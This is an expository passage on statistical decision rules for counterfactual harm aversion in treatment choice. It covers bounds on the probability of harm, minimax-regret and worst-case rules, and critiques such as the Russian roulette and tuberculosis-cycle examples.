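An agent should act if P(H) is below ATE/λ. When it knows only a range for P(H), there are three possibilities:

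- The upper bound is below ATE/λ. Acting is better than the default whatever the true harm is.
- The lower bound is at or above ATE/λ. Acting is never better than the default.
- The threshold lies inside the range. Some populations that fit the data favour acting and others favour the default.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. When the threshold lies outside the range of possible harm, one option dominates and the agent needs no further principle. This is always true of a treatment with a negative ATE, because the threshold is then below zero and harm cannot be negative. The width of the range matters only if the threshold falls inside it, although critics often call the harm-averse rule uninformative because the range is wide.

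Watson and Beckers define the largest harm aversion that still justifies treatment as

λ* = ATE / (upper bound on P(H)).

λ* is 1.33 for the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, 1.75 with the survey added, and 2.33 with the observational shares that Dawid and Senn used. When harm is at its upper bound, 1 + λ* is the ratio of people helped to people harmed. In the trial alone, that ratio is 49 to 21.

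A trial report could include λ* without specifying how heavily to weigh harm, and each doctor could compare it with their own λ. The ATE divided by the lower bound gives the corresponding threshold for refusing treatment. For the invented groups A and B, the bounds leave the choice between treating everyone and treating nobody undecided only when λ is between 3.3 and 6.2.

### Putting the upper bound in place of harm

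Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model use the upper bound as if it were the true harm. An agent that follows this rule acts exactly when its λ is below λ*, so it never accepts a worse trade than its λ allows.

The drawback is that the agent may stay with the default when it should not. At λ = 2, a doctor who has only the trial data would leave every patient untreated. If the drug harms nobody, 28 of every 100 patients die when the drug would have saved them. Those deaths do not count as harm, because the doctor took the default action.

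The guarantee also covers only the comparison with the default. The rule cannot distinguish the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' introductory example, because their recovery rates are the same. All the treatments share one default recovery rate q, and raising a treatment's recovery rate p raises its ATE and never raises its upper bound on harm, min(q, 1 − p). An agent that has only recovery rates therefore ranks treatments by recovery rate, however large its λ. If treatment 2 cured 81% of patients instead of 80%, the agent would prefer it to the harmless treatment 1. Harm aversion would affect only the choice between the top-ranked treatment and the default. For harm to change the ranking, the doctor needs covariates, observational data or an assumption that distinguishes the treatments.

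### Worst case or smallest regret

With λ = 2 and the trial data alone, the value of treating rather than not treating is 0.28 − 2P(H), measured in recoveries per patient. It ranges from −0.14 if the probability of harm is at its upper bound to 0.28 if there is no harm.

Under the worst-case criterion, or maximin, a doctor chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Withholding treatment is certain to be worth 0, and treating could be worth −0.14, so the doctor withholds treatment. When the choice is between one treatment and the default, maximin gives the same decision as the upper-bound rule.

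An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. Under minimax regret, the doctor picks the option with the smallest maximum regret across states.

| | If harm is 0 | If harm is 0.21 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | worth 0.28, regret 0 | worth −0.14, regret 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Do not treat | worth 0, regret 0.28 | worth 0, regret 0 | 0.28 |

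This doctor treats. More generally, suppose the value of treating ranges from L, which is negative, to U, which is positive. The largest regret is −L from treating and U from withholding, so the doctor treats if U is greater than −L, or equivalently if the midpoint (L + U)/2 is above zero. Because the value of treating falls linearly with P(H), the doctor treats when the midpoint of the range for P(H) is below ATE/λ. Here the midpoint is 0.105 and the threshold is 0.14.

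Under this rule, the trial justifies treatment for λ up to 2.67, exactly twice λ*. The factor is always two when the lower bound on harm is zero, so a doctor who minimises regret makes the same choice as one who assumes the worst case but has half the harm aversion.

Two considerations favour the midpoint. λ already gives harm extra weight, and using the upper bound as well adds a second layer of caution that the doctor may not have intended. A doctor who thought every value in the range equally likely would also choose the midpoint, because only the average of the doctor's beliefs about P(H) affects the expected value of treating. But a doctor who has promised patients that treatment will help more than 1 + λ of them for each one it harms can be certain of keeping that promise only by using the upper bound. The midpoint is also only as sensible as the end points, and here the upper one describes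 a drug that kills everyone who would have survived without it. A doctor who finds that incredible would do better to state an explicit assumption, such as a positive correlation between the two outcomes, than to give that end point half the weight.

### Treating a random share of patients

If the doctor may treat a random share t of patients, the largest regret is the larger of 0.28 × (1 − t) and 0.14 × t. The two are equal at t = 2/3, where the largest regret is 0.093, compared with 0.14 for treating everyone. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula for two treatments A and B whose average results lie between L_A and U_A and between L_B and U_B. If either might be the better one, the share to give B is

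(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

When A is the default, both of A's limits are 0, and the formula gives 0.28/(0.28 + 0.14) = 2/3. A worst-case planner would not split the population.

Manski defends splitting as a way to balance two errors, giving A when B is better and giving B when A is better. Splitting makes some of each error but limits how bad either can be. He argues more broadly that researchers should not pick one hypothesis from several that fit the data equally well, for example by preferring the simplest. They should list the possibilities that the data and credible assumptions allow, and society should decide what it values. The decision-maker then applies a criterion to both. Manski accepts that the resulting choice can only be called reasonable, not optimal. For harm, this means researchers would estimate the range for P(H), and doctors, patients or regulators would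 choose λ.

Splitting gives identical patients different treatments, and a doctor with only one patient would have to choose at random. The doctor also learns nothing about harm, because the results only estimate p and q again.

*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) examines how sampling error changes the decision. The decision-maker has a normally distributed estimate of the midpoint of the range of possible effects and knows the range's half-width. If the half-width is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the minimax-regret rule is to treat whenever the estimate is positive, as if the midpoint were the true effect. If the range is wider, the rule is to randomise unless the estimate is far enough from zero.

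In the 49% and 21% trial with λ = 2, the estimated midpoint is p − 2q = 0.07 and the half-width is 0.21. If we take that half-width as known, a doctor with 1,000 patients in each arm should treat two thirds of patients, while a doctor with 32 or fewer in each arm should treat everyone if the estimate is positive. The doctor with the smaller trial doesn't need to randomise because the noise in the estimate already makes the decision random. The criterion averages over all the trials that might have taken place, including some small trials that would have led the doctor to withhold treatment. That is unlikely to satisfy a patient who asks why two doctors with the same estimates act differently, and Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that randomising so widely may be controversial.

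### Different policies for different patients

Ben-Michael and colleagues apply these criteria to policies that assign treatment according to patients' recorded characteristics. They look for the policy that minimises the largest possible loss relative to one of three reference policies: treating nobody, treating everyone, or an "oracle" that knows the true harm rate in every group. For a harm-averse agent with no other treatment costs, each reference amounts to using a different point in the range for harm. The table shows what this implies for choosing between treating everyone and treating nobody.

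| Reference policy | Figure used for harm | Trial alone: treat if λ is below | Trial and Watson–Beckers survey | Trial with groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | upper bound | 1.33 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| Oracle | midpoint | 2.67 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Treat everyone | lower bound | any value | any value | 6.2 |

The choice of reference determines which mistakes count. An agent that compares itself with treating nobody can do worse than that reference only by treating, so it errs towards withholding treatment. If the reference is treating everyone, the agent can do worse only by withholding. Within a single group, when only recovery rates are known, it then treats whenever the average effect is positive, so harm aversion has no effect on the decision.

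The largest possible loss depends only on recovery rates, even though the underlying utility depends on counterfactuals. Analysts can therefore learn these policies from data with existing software. As with Kallus's estimator, they must also predict which term in the upper bound is smaller for each patient, and the error this adds grows with λ.

Their application uses the data on intensive-care patients and pulmonary-artery catheters that Wu and colleagues also analysed. They estimate that the procedure raises 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average, though it seems to help some groups. They value a life saved at 1 and vary the loss for a death caused by the procedure from 0.5 to 2, so λ ranges from −0.5 to 1.

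The analysis begins with simple rules that use only a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. At λ = 0, the rule gives the catheter to patients without such an order whose estimated chance is below 50%. As λ rises, the cut-off falls. When the reference is to never use the catheter, the cut-off falls until no patient receives one, but when the reference is the oracle, some patients with a low chance of survival still receive one at λ = 1.

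They also fit decision trees to ten clinical variables and report the worst case for each kind of error. A policy that gives almost nobody the catheter could be failing to help up to 25% of patients, and one that gives it to almost everyone could be harming up to 30%. Both figures assume that the recorded characteristics capture every difference between patients who did and did not get the catheter, which is a strong assumption when doctors decided at the bedside who got it. The application still shows that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of λ, so a hospital should settle on the reference before it sees which patients each option would exclude.

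### Ordered outcomes

Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, extend the minimax-regret policy to outcomes with more than two levels. They divide people into those who end up strictly better off with the treatment and everyone else. If treatment brings a gain G to each person who benefits and a loss L to each person who does not, it is worthwhile when the share who benefit exceeds L/(G + L), which is one half when the gain and loss are equal. A trial gives only a range for that share, so the minimax-regret policy again uses the midpoint of the range and treats if it exceeds the threshold.

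In the earlier example with death, disability and full recovery, the share who benefit lies between 0.1 and 0.7. At the midpoint of 0.4, treatment is worthwhile only if the loss is less than two thirds of the gain.

This utility does not express harm aversion, however, because it puts a patient whom the drug kills in the same group as a patient who would have died anyway. With binary outcomes and fixed recovery rates, every extra person the drug harms comes with an extra person it helps. The utility counts the extra gain but no extra loss, so it ranks the more harmful drug higher. It suits a treatment whose main drawback is that many people take it without benefiting. A harm-averse agent could use the same approach by separating people the treatment leaves worse off from everyone else.

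### Penalties that a trial can measure

An agent can also avoid the range by choosing a utility whose expected value the data determine. Koch and Imai showed that these are the additive utilities, which are sums of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. Such a utility can still account for what would have happened under the other action. For instance, a doctor could subtract a penalty μ for each treated patient who would have recovered without treatment. The trial's untreated arm directly measures the size of that group, since 21% of its patients recover.

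An additive utility can penalize unnecessary treatment, but the penalty is the same whether the patient survives the drug or dies from it, so the utility can't single out lethal treatment. Koch and colleagues describe an agent with such a utility as caring about counterfactual outcomes but not about how they are correlated. To this agent, a drug that affects nobody is as good as one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%.

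In the 49% and 21% trial, the doctor with the penalty μ treats if 0.28 is greater than 0.21μ, which means μ must be below 1.33. This limit equals λ*, because penalising the treatment of everyone who would have recovered without the drug has the same effect as assuming that the drug kills them all.

The example also shows why, with only two options, any additive loss gives the same ranking as some ordinary loss. Treating is worth Y_1 − μY_0 and not treating is worth Y_0. Adding μY_0 to both doesn't change the ranking, and it makes treating worth Y_1 and not treating worth (1 + μ)Y_0. The doctor therefore counts a recovery without the drug as worth 1 + μ recoveries with it.

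Additive losses can represent more kinds of preferences when there are three or more options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The judge wants to avoid crimes that a stricter decision would have prevented, and also wants to avoid burdening arrestees who would have committed no crime under a more lenient decision. A penalty for a preventable crime depends on what the same person would do under both release and supervision, so data do not determine its expected value. A penalty for an unnecessary burden depends only on the outcome under the more lenient option, so its expected value is identifiable.

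No ordinary loss can reproduce the penalty for unnecessary detention. Part of that penalty depends on what the arrestee would have done under supervision. Subtracting that part from all three options, as in the two-option case, would make the loss from release depend on the outcome under supervision.

Koch and Imai also provide a computer-algebra test that shows, without any data, whether a proposed loss is identifiable. Researchers could run it before a study to check whether the study could evaluate their objective. A harm-averse agent will usually find that it could not, and would then have to decide whether avoiding unnecessary treatment is close enough to what the agent cares about. It might be for a drug with unpleasant side effects, but if a drug may kill people who would otherwise live, avoiding unnecessary treatment is a different concern from avoiding those deaths.

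### When to measure another characteristic

The choice between these rules matters only when the threshold lies inside the range, and even then the largest possible regret limits how much it matters. At λ = 2, a doctor who gives everyone the drug in the 49% and 21% trial falls short of the better of the two uniform policies by at most 14 recoveries per 100 patients. If a narrower range reduced this shortfall to a fraction of one recovery, more research on harm would hardly be worth funding. But here no rule, even a randomised one, brings the largest regret below 9 per 100, whereas recording one more patient characteristic can bring it to zero.

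The earlier splits of that trial into equal halves show what makes a characteristic useful. The table gives λ* within each half.

| Characteristic recorded | λ* in one half | λ* in the other half | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 for everyone | – | undecided |
| Age | younger: 1.8 | older: 0.65 | undecided in both halves |
| Severity | mild: 5 | severe: 3 | treat everyone |
| Genetic variant | carriers: 7 | non-carriers: average effect negative | treat carriers only |

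A doctor who chooses the rule with the best worst-case result, and knows nothing about patients' characteristics, treats nobody and gains nothing. If the doctor knows severity, treating everyone is sure to be worth at least 16 recoveries per 100 patients after the penalty for harm. If the doctor knows the genetic variant, treating only carriers is sure to be worth at least 25. Every rule based on regret or the worst case then leads to the same decision, so it doesn't matter which one the doctor uses.

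By the rule of thumb, trial bounds support treatment at λ = 2 only if it more than triples a group's recovery rate or cuts its failure rate to less than a third. The drug cuts the failure rate of mild cases to a sixth and raises the recovery rate of severe cases fourfold. It raises the recovery rate of younger patients only 2.8-fold, just short of the threshold. Age still helps a doctor who minimises regret, who would treat the younger patients and not the older ones, but that decision depends on the regret rule. A researcher with rough recovery rates from earlier studies can make this check before paying for a new blood test.

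Measured covariates are often too weak to settle the decision. In the HIV trial that Liang and Wu analysed, using covariates raised λ* only from 0.27 to 0.37. A doctor with λ = 0.5 would still have to choose a rule, because the midpoint would favour the drug combination and the upper bound would not. Adding similar covariates would probably not change this, but a much better predictor of the outcome might.

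Another study can also help even if its own range is wide. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose records put the same survival rate at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If their patients are alike, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the narrowest range does not affect the result. The value of a new range for harm likewise depends on where it lies relative to ATE/λ. At λ = 2 the threshold is 0.14, so a study that puts harm between 0 and 0.13 settles the decision, while one that puts it between 0.13 and 0.15 does not.

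A doctor must also be able to observe the characteristic before deciding. Doctors can easily ask patients which treatment they prefer, but in the Watson–Beckers data the answer doesn't settle whether to treat the 30% who would rather avoid the drug when λ = 2. The value of treating them ranges from −0.37 to 0.23, so a doctor who maximises the worst-case value and a doctor who minimises the worst-case regret would both withhold the drug, although it raises these patients' recovery rate by 23 percentage points.

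## Objections to letting counterfactual harm decide

All the rules for deciding when the range of possible harm is wide assume that harm deserves extra weight. Several statisticians reject that assumption. Some object that it leaves patients worse off, and others think it leads to absurd or inconsistent choices.

### The recoveries lost by withholding treatment

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that a doctor should treat a patient whenever the average effect is positive among similar patients. Within such a group, no rule can produce more recoveries than choosing the option with the higher recovery rate. In the 49% and 21% trial, a doctor with λ = 2 who assumes the worst about harm withholds the drug, and 28 more patients in every 100 die than if the doctor prescribed it.

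Better information about harm might not change the doctor's decision. Even if the doctor learned that P(H) is exactly 0.21, the doctor would still withhold the drug, knowing that more patients will die without it. The patients would probably disagree. None of them knows which of the four types they belong to, and each is more than twice as likely to survive with the drug as without it, so anyone who mainly wants to live will ask for it, including the people it would kill.

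Defenders of harm aversion reply that a decision-maker may care about more than the number of survivors. Koch and colleagues argue that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility but not prescribe the utility itself, because that choice reflects the decision-maker's preferences, ethics or legal duties. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, criticise harm-averse rules but suggest that a society might keep the principle "first, do no harm" even though it sometimes leads to bad decisions, just as it enforces laws that sometimes produce unjust results.

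This reply shows that a harm-averse doctor has not miscalculated, but it gives the doctor little to say to a patient who wants the drug. The rule is easiest to defend when λ is the patient's own, because some people may dread being killed by a drug more than dying of their disease.

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics requires the extra weight. A doctor can give the drug to someone it kills or withhold it from someone it would save. Each error leads to one death that the other choice would have prevented. The errors differ only in that giving the drug counts as doing something. Sarvet and Stensrud also cite the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who apply a standard of due care to imposing risks. A doctor can meet that standard with either of two treatments that trials have found equally good, even if each kills some patients whom the other would save. Sarvet and Stensrud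 therefore propose a second definition, interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's known characteristics.

In the 49% and 21% trial, the drug causes no harm under the interventionist definition. Sarvet and Stensrud showed that trial and observational data establish counterfactual harm only when they also establish a negative average effect in some group, so the interventionist and counterfactual definitions disagree mainly about harm that the data neither rule out nor prove.

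### Pairs of outcomes that nobody observes

Dawid and Senn also object that P(H) describes pairs of outcomes, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. Suppose two populations have the same p and q but different values of P(H). If doctors treat everyone in both, the same share survives in each, and the same is true if they treat no one. It is hard to see why a doctor should act differently in two populations when nobody could tell the results apart. Sarvet and Stensrud recall that Dawid once compared the four types of patient to an "imaginary can-opener", from the joke about a stranded economist who opens tinned food by assuming he has one.

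One reply is that data can refute some claims about pairs of potential outcomes, as they do for the men in Mueller and Pearl's drug trial. But the example doesn't show that anyone needs the pairs, because the drug's average effects, taken separately for men who would choose it and men who would not, reveal the same harm.

Another reply is that an agent can avoid relying on anything unobservable by using the upper bound on P(H) in place of harm, because the bound contains only recovery rates. The objection then applies to the agent's reason for caring about the bound, and there the two sides probably disagree more about ethics than about statistics. Courts ask whether a particular patient would have lived without a drug, and people understand the question even though no experiment can settle it.

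Mueller and Pearl defend their approach on the grounds that it targets a specific individual, whereas ordinary methods target a group resembling that person. This is an overstatement, because a bound on P(H) also describes a group.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil construct a case in which harm aversion gives an answer that nobody would accept. A player must fire a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The player counts a life saved by switching as +0.5 and a life lost by switching as −1, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the probabilities are:

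| | Would live with the new gun | Would die with the new gun |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with the old gun | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Would die with the old gun | 6/42 | 1/42 |

Switching is then worth 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player keeps the more dangerous gun. Switching raises the average chance of survival by only 1/42, and P(H) is 5/42, so any player with λ above 0.2 also keeps it.

The result depends on the two guns' outcomes being independent. Suppose one wheel with 42 slots decides the outcome for both guns, with slots 1 to 7 fatal for the old gun and slots 1 to 6 fatal for the new one. The risks are still 1/6 and 1/7, but the new gun never kills anyone who would have survived the old one, so P(H) is 0 and the player should switch whatever the value of λ. This strengthens the objection, because a sensible player would not care whether the two guns shared a wheel.

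Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to treat each potential outcome as random. They average over the chance in each outcome, which gives survival probabilities of 6/7 and 5/6, before applying the asymmetric weights. Switching is now worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player takes the safer gun. Under their definition, Richens and colleagues compare outcomes before averaging, and the order matters because of the cut-off at zero.

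Gelman and Mikhaeil do not apply this solution to every case. In their second example, an antidote for an otherwise fatal snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have an unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but each death now results from a fixed trait of the patient. They accept that a harm-averse doctor might keep the old antidote here, because switching would kill particular people who would have lived with the old one.

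In a third example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The outcomes are fixed in advance, but the number is unrelated to anything that matters about the customer. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random, and that whether to do so depends on why the decision-maker wants to avoid harm. In a later blog post, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), Gelman endorsed the view that real-world outcomes are random.

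### Problems with averaging first

Randomness alone does not remove the paradox. Beckers defines counterfactuals so that two outcomes that depend on pure chance are independent, an idea he traces to several remarks by Dawid. Under this definition, P(H) for the new gun is 5/42, and a player with λ = 1 keeps the old gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal gives a different answer because it does the calculation in a different order.

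Koch and colleagues raise three problems with that order. The first is that the proposal has no unique form. When outcomes are 0 or 1, one can write the value of switching as a comparison of Y_1 with Y_0 or as the product formula

0.5 × (1 − Y_0) × Y_1 − Y_0 × (1 − Y_1).

The comparison and the product formula agree for every pair of outcomes. But with survival probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7, the comparison favours the new gun, while the product formula again gives −1/21. Someone has to choose between them, because a table of utilities does not determine which to use.

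The second problem is that the proposal removes harm aversion, so "first, do no harm" no longer affects the agent's decisions. If an agent has two options and compares only average outcomes, then under mild conditions, maximizing some ordinary utility function always leads to the same choice. In the roulette case, the player picks the gun with the higher survival rate.

The third problem concerns the independence axiom, a standard principle of rational choice (unrelated to independence of outcomes). It requires that an agent who prefers one prospect to another still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Koch and colleagues score treating and not treating separately, and treating scores zero whenever it lowers average survival. A treatment that kills 60% of people and saves the other 40% therefore scores the same as one that kills everybody, although the axiom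 requires the first to score higher. This problem seems less serious than the other two, because Gelman and Mikhaeil score the switch from not treating to treating as a whole, which gives the first treatment −0.2 and the second −1.

The second problem is also limited in scope, because it assumes that people differ only in recorded ways. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine two kinds of headache patients, some whose migraines never respond to a drug and others who respond with some probability. They would average over chance within each kind and keep the extra weight for differences between kinds, even if nobody knows which kind a patient is. Harm then means the amount by which an action lowers a person's own chance of recovery, averaged over people.

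That version keeps harm aversion, but the agent has to estimate harm again. In the 49% and 21% trial, this harm can be anything from 0 to 0.21, as before, because the data also fit a population in which everyone's chances are 0 or 1. But assumptions are more powerful under this definition. Under stochastic monotonicity, harm in the new sense is zero, so the agent should treat at any λ, while the ordinary P(H) could still be as high as 0.149.

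### Preferences over pairs of outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that harm-averse utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximises an expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportion does not change its preference between them (independence). Small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference (continuity).

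Koch and colleagues reply that whether harm aversion violates the axioms depends on what the agent's preferences are about. If they are only about who lives and who dies, it does, because two drugs with the same survival rate can have different values. If a prospect also includes what would have happened to each person under the other actions, expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms. Koch and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences over such prospects that satisfy the axioms come from some counterfactual utility.

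The proof is correct because it applies the original theorem to a larger set of prospects. It refutes the charge of incoherence, but it can't show that counterfactual outcomes are worth caring about. If prospects included birthdays, an agent that cared whether patients were born on a Tuesday would also count as coherent.

Koch and colleagues give two arguments that counterfactual harm should count in decisions. One is a version of the roulette case in which a judge either releases an arrestee or sets cash bail, which may mean detention. The share of arrestees who commit no new crime before trial is 5/6 with release and 6/7 with bail. If an arrestee's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a new crime in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who prefers release no longer seems foolish, even though bail leads to slightly less crime, because coercion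 by the state needs a stronger justification than leaving people alone.

The example is a persuasive argument for release, but a less persuasive one for letting counterfactual harm decide. Bail seems wrong here because it burdens the 5/6 of arrestees who would have committed no crime if released. Koch and colleagues' utility counts only the 12% whom bail causes to be rearrested, and gives no weight to the 71% who commit no crime either way. A flat penalty for detention would favour release without any counterfactuals, as would an additive penalty for detaining people needlessly.

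They also argue that people do choose this way. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices. A utility that includes regret over the option not taken can explain both if the gambles are independent. But psychologists have other explanations for the pattern, and how people gamble is weak evidence about how doctors should decide.

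### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud describe a case in which comparing three options by harm gives a circular ranking. A patient with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The table shows the invented outcomes, ranked from worst to best.

| Rank | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
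| 2 | Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5 | Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6 | Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |
| | Expected utility, using the rank as utility | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Trials of each pair would give only bounds on the proportions of patients who gain and lose. Patients are worse off with strong antibiotics than with no treatment only if they end up at rank 2 and would have had latent tuberculosis if untreated. Half of patients end up at rank 2, and at most a sixth of all patients would have died untreated, so between 1/3 and 1/2 are worse off. The other bounds follow in the same way.

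| Switch | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. If each switch cost a small fee, the doctor would end up back at no treatment with less money. Economists call this a money pump. The cycle does not depend on an odd pairing of outcomes, since it turns into ties only if the patients who do worst on one treatment do best on the next.

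Sawant and Stensrud say the cycle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. The rule gives equal weight to the sixth of patients who escape death by taking strong antibiotics and the sixth who escape side effects by taking weak ones. Expected utility does not have this problem, and here it ranks the three options equally. But its ranking depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give one plausible scale that puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order.

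The rule that produces the cycle is not very harm-averse. If the rule gives harm a weight of 1 + λ, the cycle can occur for λ below 1, for instance when patients keep the same rank under every treatment. For λ above 1, the doctor never switches from no treatment to a treatment, so the cycle never starts.

Richens and colleagues' rule, which weighs the size of each loss, cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the rule favours switching from treatment A to B and from B to C. Each switch then has an average gain larger than λ times its expected harm. A patient never loses more by going from A to C than the sum of the losses from A to B and from B to C. The average gain from A to C is the sum of the two average gains, so it is larger than λ times the expected harm of that switch, and the rule favours C over A. In the tuberculosis example, with ranks as utilities, every switch has an average gain of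 zero and some harm, so a doctor who follows the rule with any positive λ never switches.

Sawant and Stensrud give a good argument against comparing treatments by the number of people harmed when outcomes have several levels. Their argument does not count against using P(H) for binary outcomes or expected harm in general.

### Fixed and shifting defaults

Koch and colleagues argue that the cycle arises because the comparison changes with the treatments on offer. Each switch compares only two of the three treatments and measures harm against the one the patient is on at the time. They see no contradiction in this, because each choice is between different pairs of outcomes and the agent's preferences over those pairs are not cyclic. This may not help a doctor who has to recommend one treatment, since the recommendations still cycle.

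The practical remedy is to measure harm against the same default for every option. Each action then has a single harm-penalised utility, and ranking actions by a single number can't produce a cycle. If the data only give a range for some of these utilities, the ranking may be unknown, but it still exists. A fixed default removes the cycle even for a doctor who only counts how many people are better or worse off. The table gives the share better off minus the share worse off under each possible default.

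| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 to 1/3 | −2/3 to −1/3 | strong antibiotics |
| Strong antibiotics | −1/3 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 | weak antibiotics |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 2/3 | −1/3 to 0 | 0 | no treatment |

Each default gives a consistent ranking, apart from possible ties, and each puts a different treatment first.

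Koch and colleagues warn that a counterfactual utility can make the ranking of two options depend on an irrelevant third, even when the set of options is fixed. In their example, the value of option a is the chance that the third option fails, and the value of option b is its own success rate, 1/2. Option a is better if the third option succeeds a quarter of the time, but b is better if the third option succeeds three quarters of the time. Harm relative to a fixed default avoids this problem because an action's value depends only on its own outcomes and the default's, so adding a fourth tuberculosis treatment would not change the order of the other three.

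### Choosing the default

The remaining dispute is about which default to use, which can matter as much as the value of λ. Suppose a doctor with λ = 2 has only the trial with 49% and 21% survival and assumes the worst about harm. If the default is no treatment, the doctor withholds the drug. If the drug has become standard care and is therefore the default, the same evidence leads the doctor to treat everyone, because withdrawing the drug would lower survival by 28 percentage points and could not be justified at any λ.

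Sawant and Stensrud's default, the current standard of care, suits medicine because doctors already have to justify departing from it. But their cycle arises because the standard changes. The first trial makes strong antibiotics the standard, and the second trial then compares weak antibiotics with them. Keeping no treatment as the default throughout would avoid the cycle, but doctors would then be measuring harm against an option they no longer offer.

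Medicine also often has several standards of care at once. Suppose two treatments each cure 80% of patients, and some patients would recover on only one of them. The average difference is zero, so a doctor with any positive λ stays with the default. Two doctors with different defaults would each regard the other's treatment as the harmful one. Up to 20% of patients could be worse off after a switch in either direction. Sarvet and Stensrud regard the doctors as equally blameless, because both follow a standard of due care.

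Richens and colleagues would probably say that harm does depend on the default. For example, Alice harms Bob by keeping the golf clubs only if he has paid for them. This makes sense when law or custom settles what a person is entitled to. It gives less guidance for a new drug, where "no treatment" and "the best existing treatment" are both natural defaults, and the choice between them may determine whether the drug counts as harmful.
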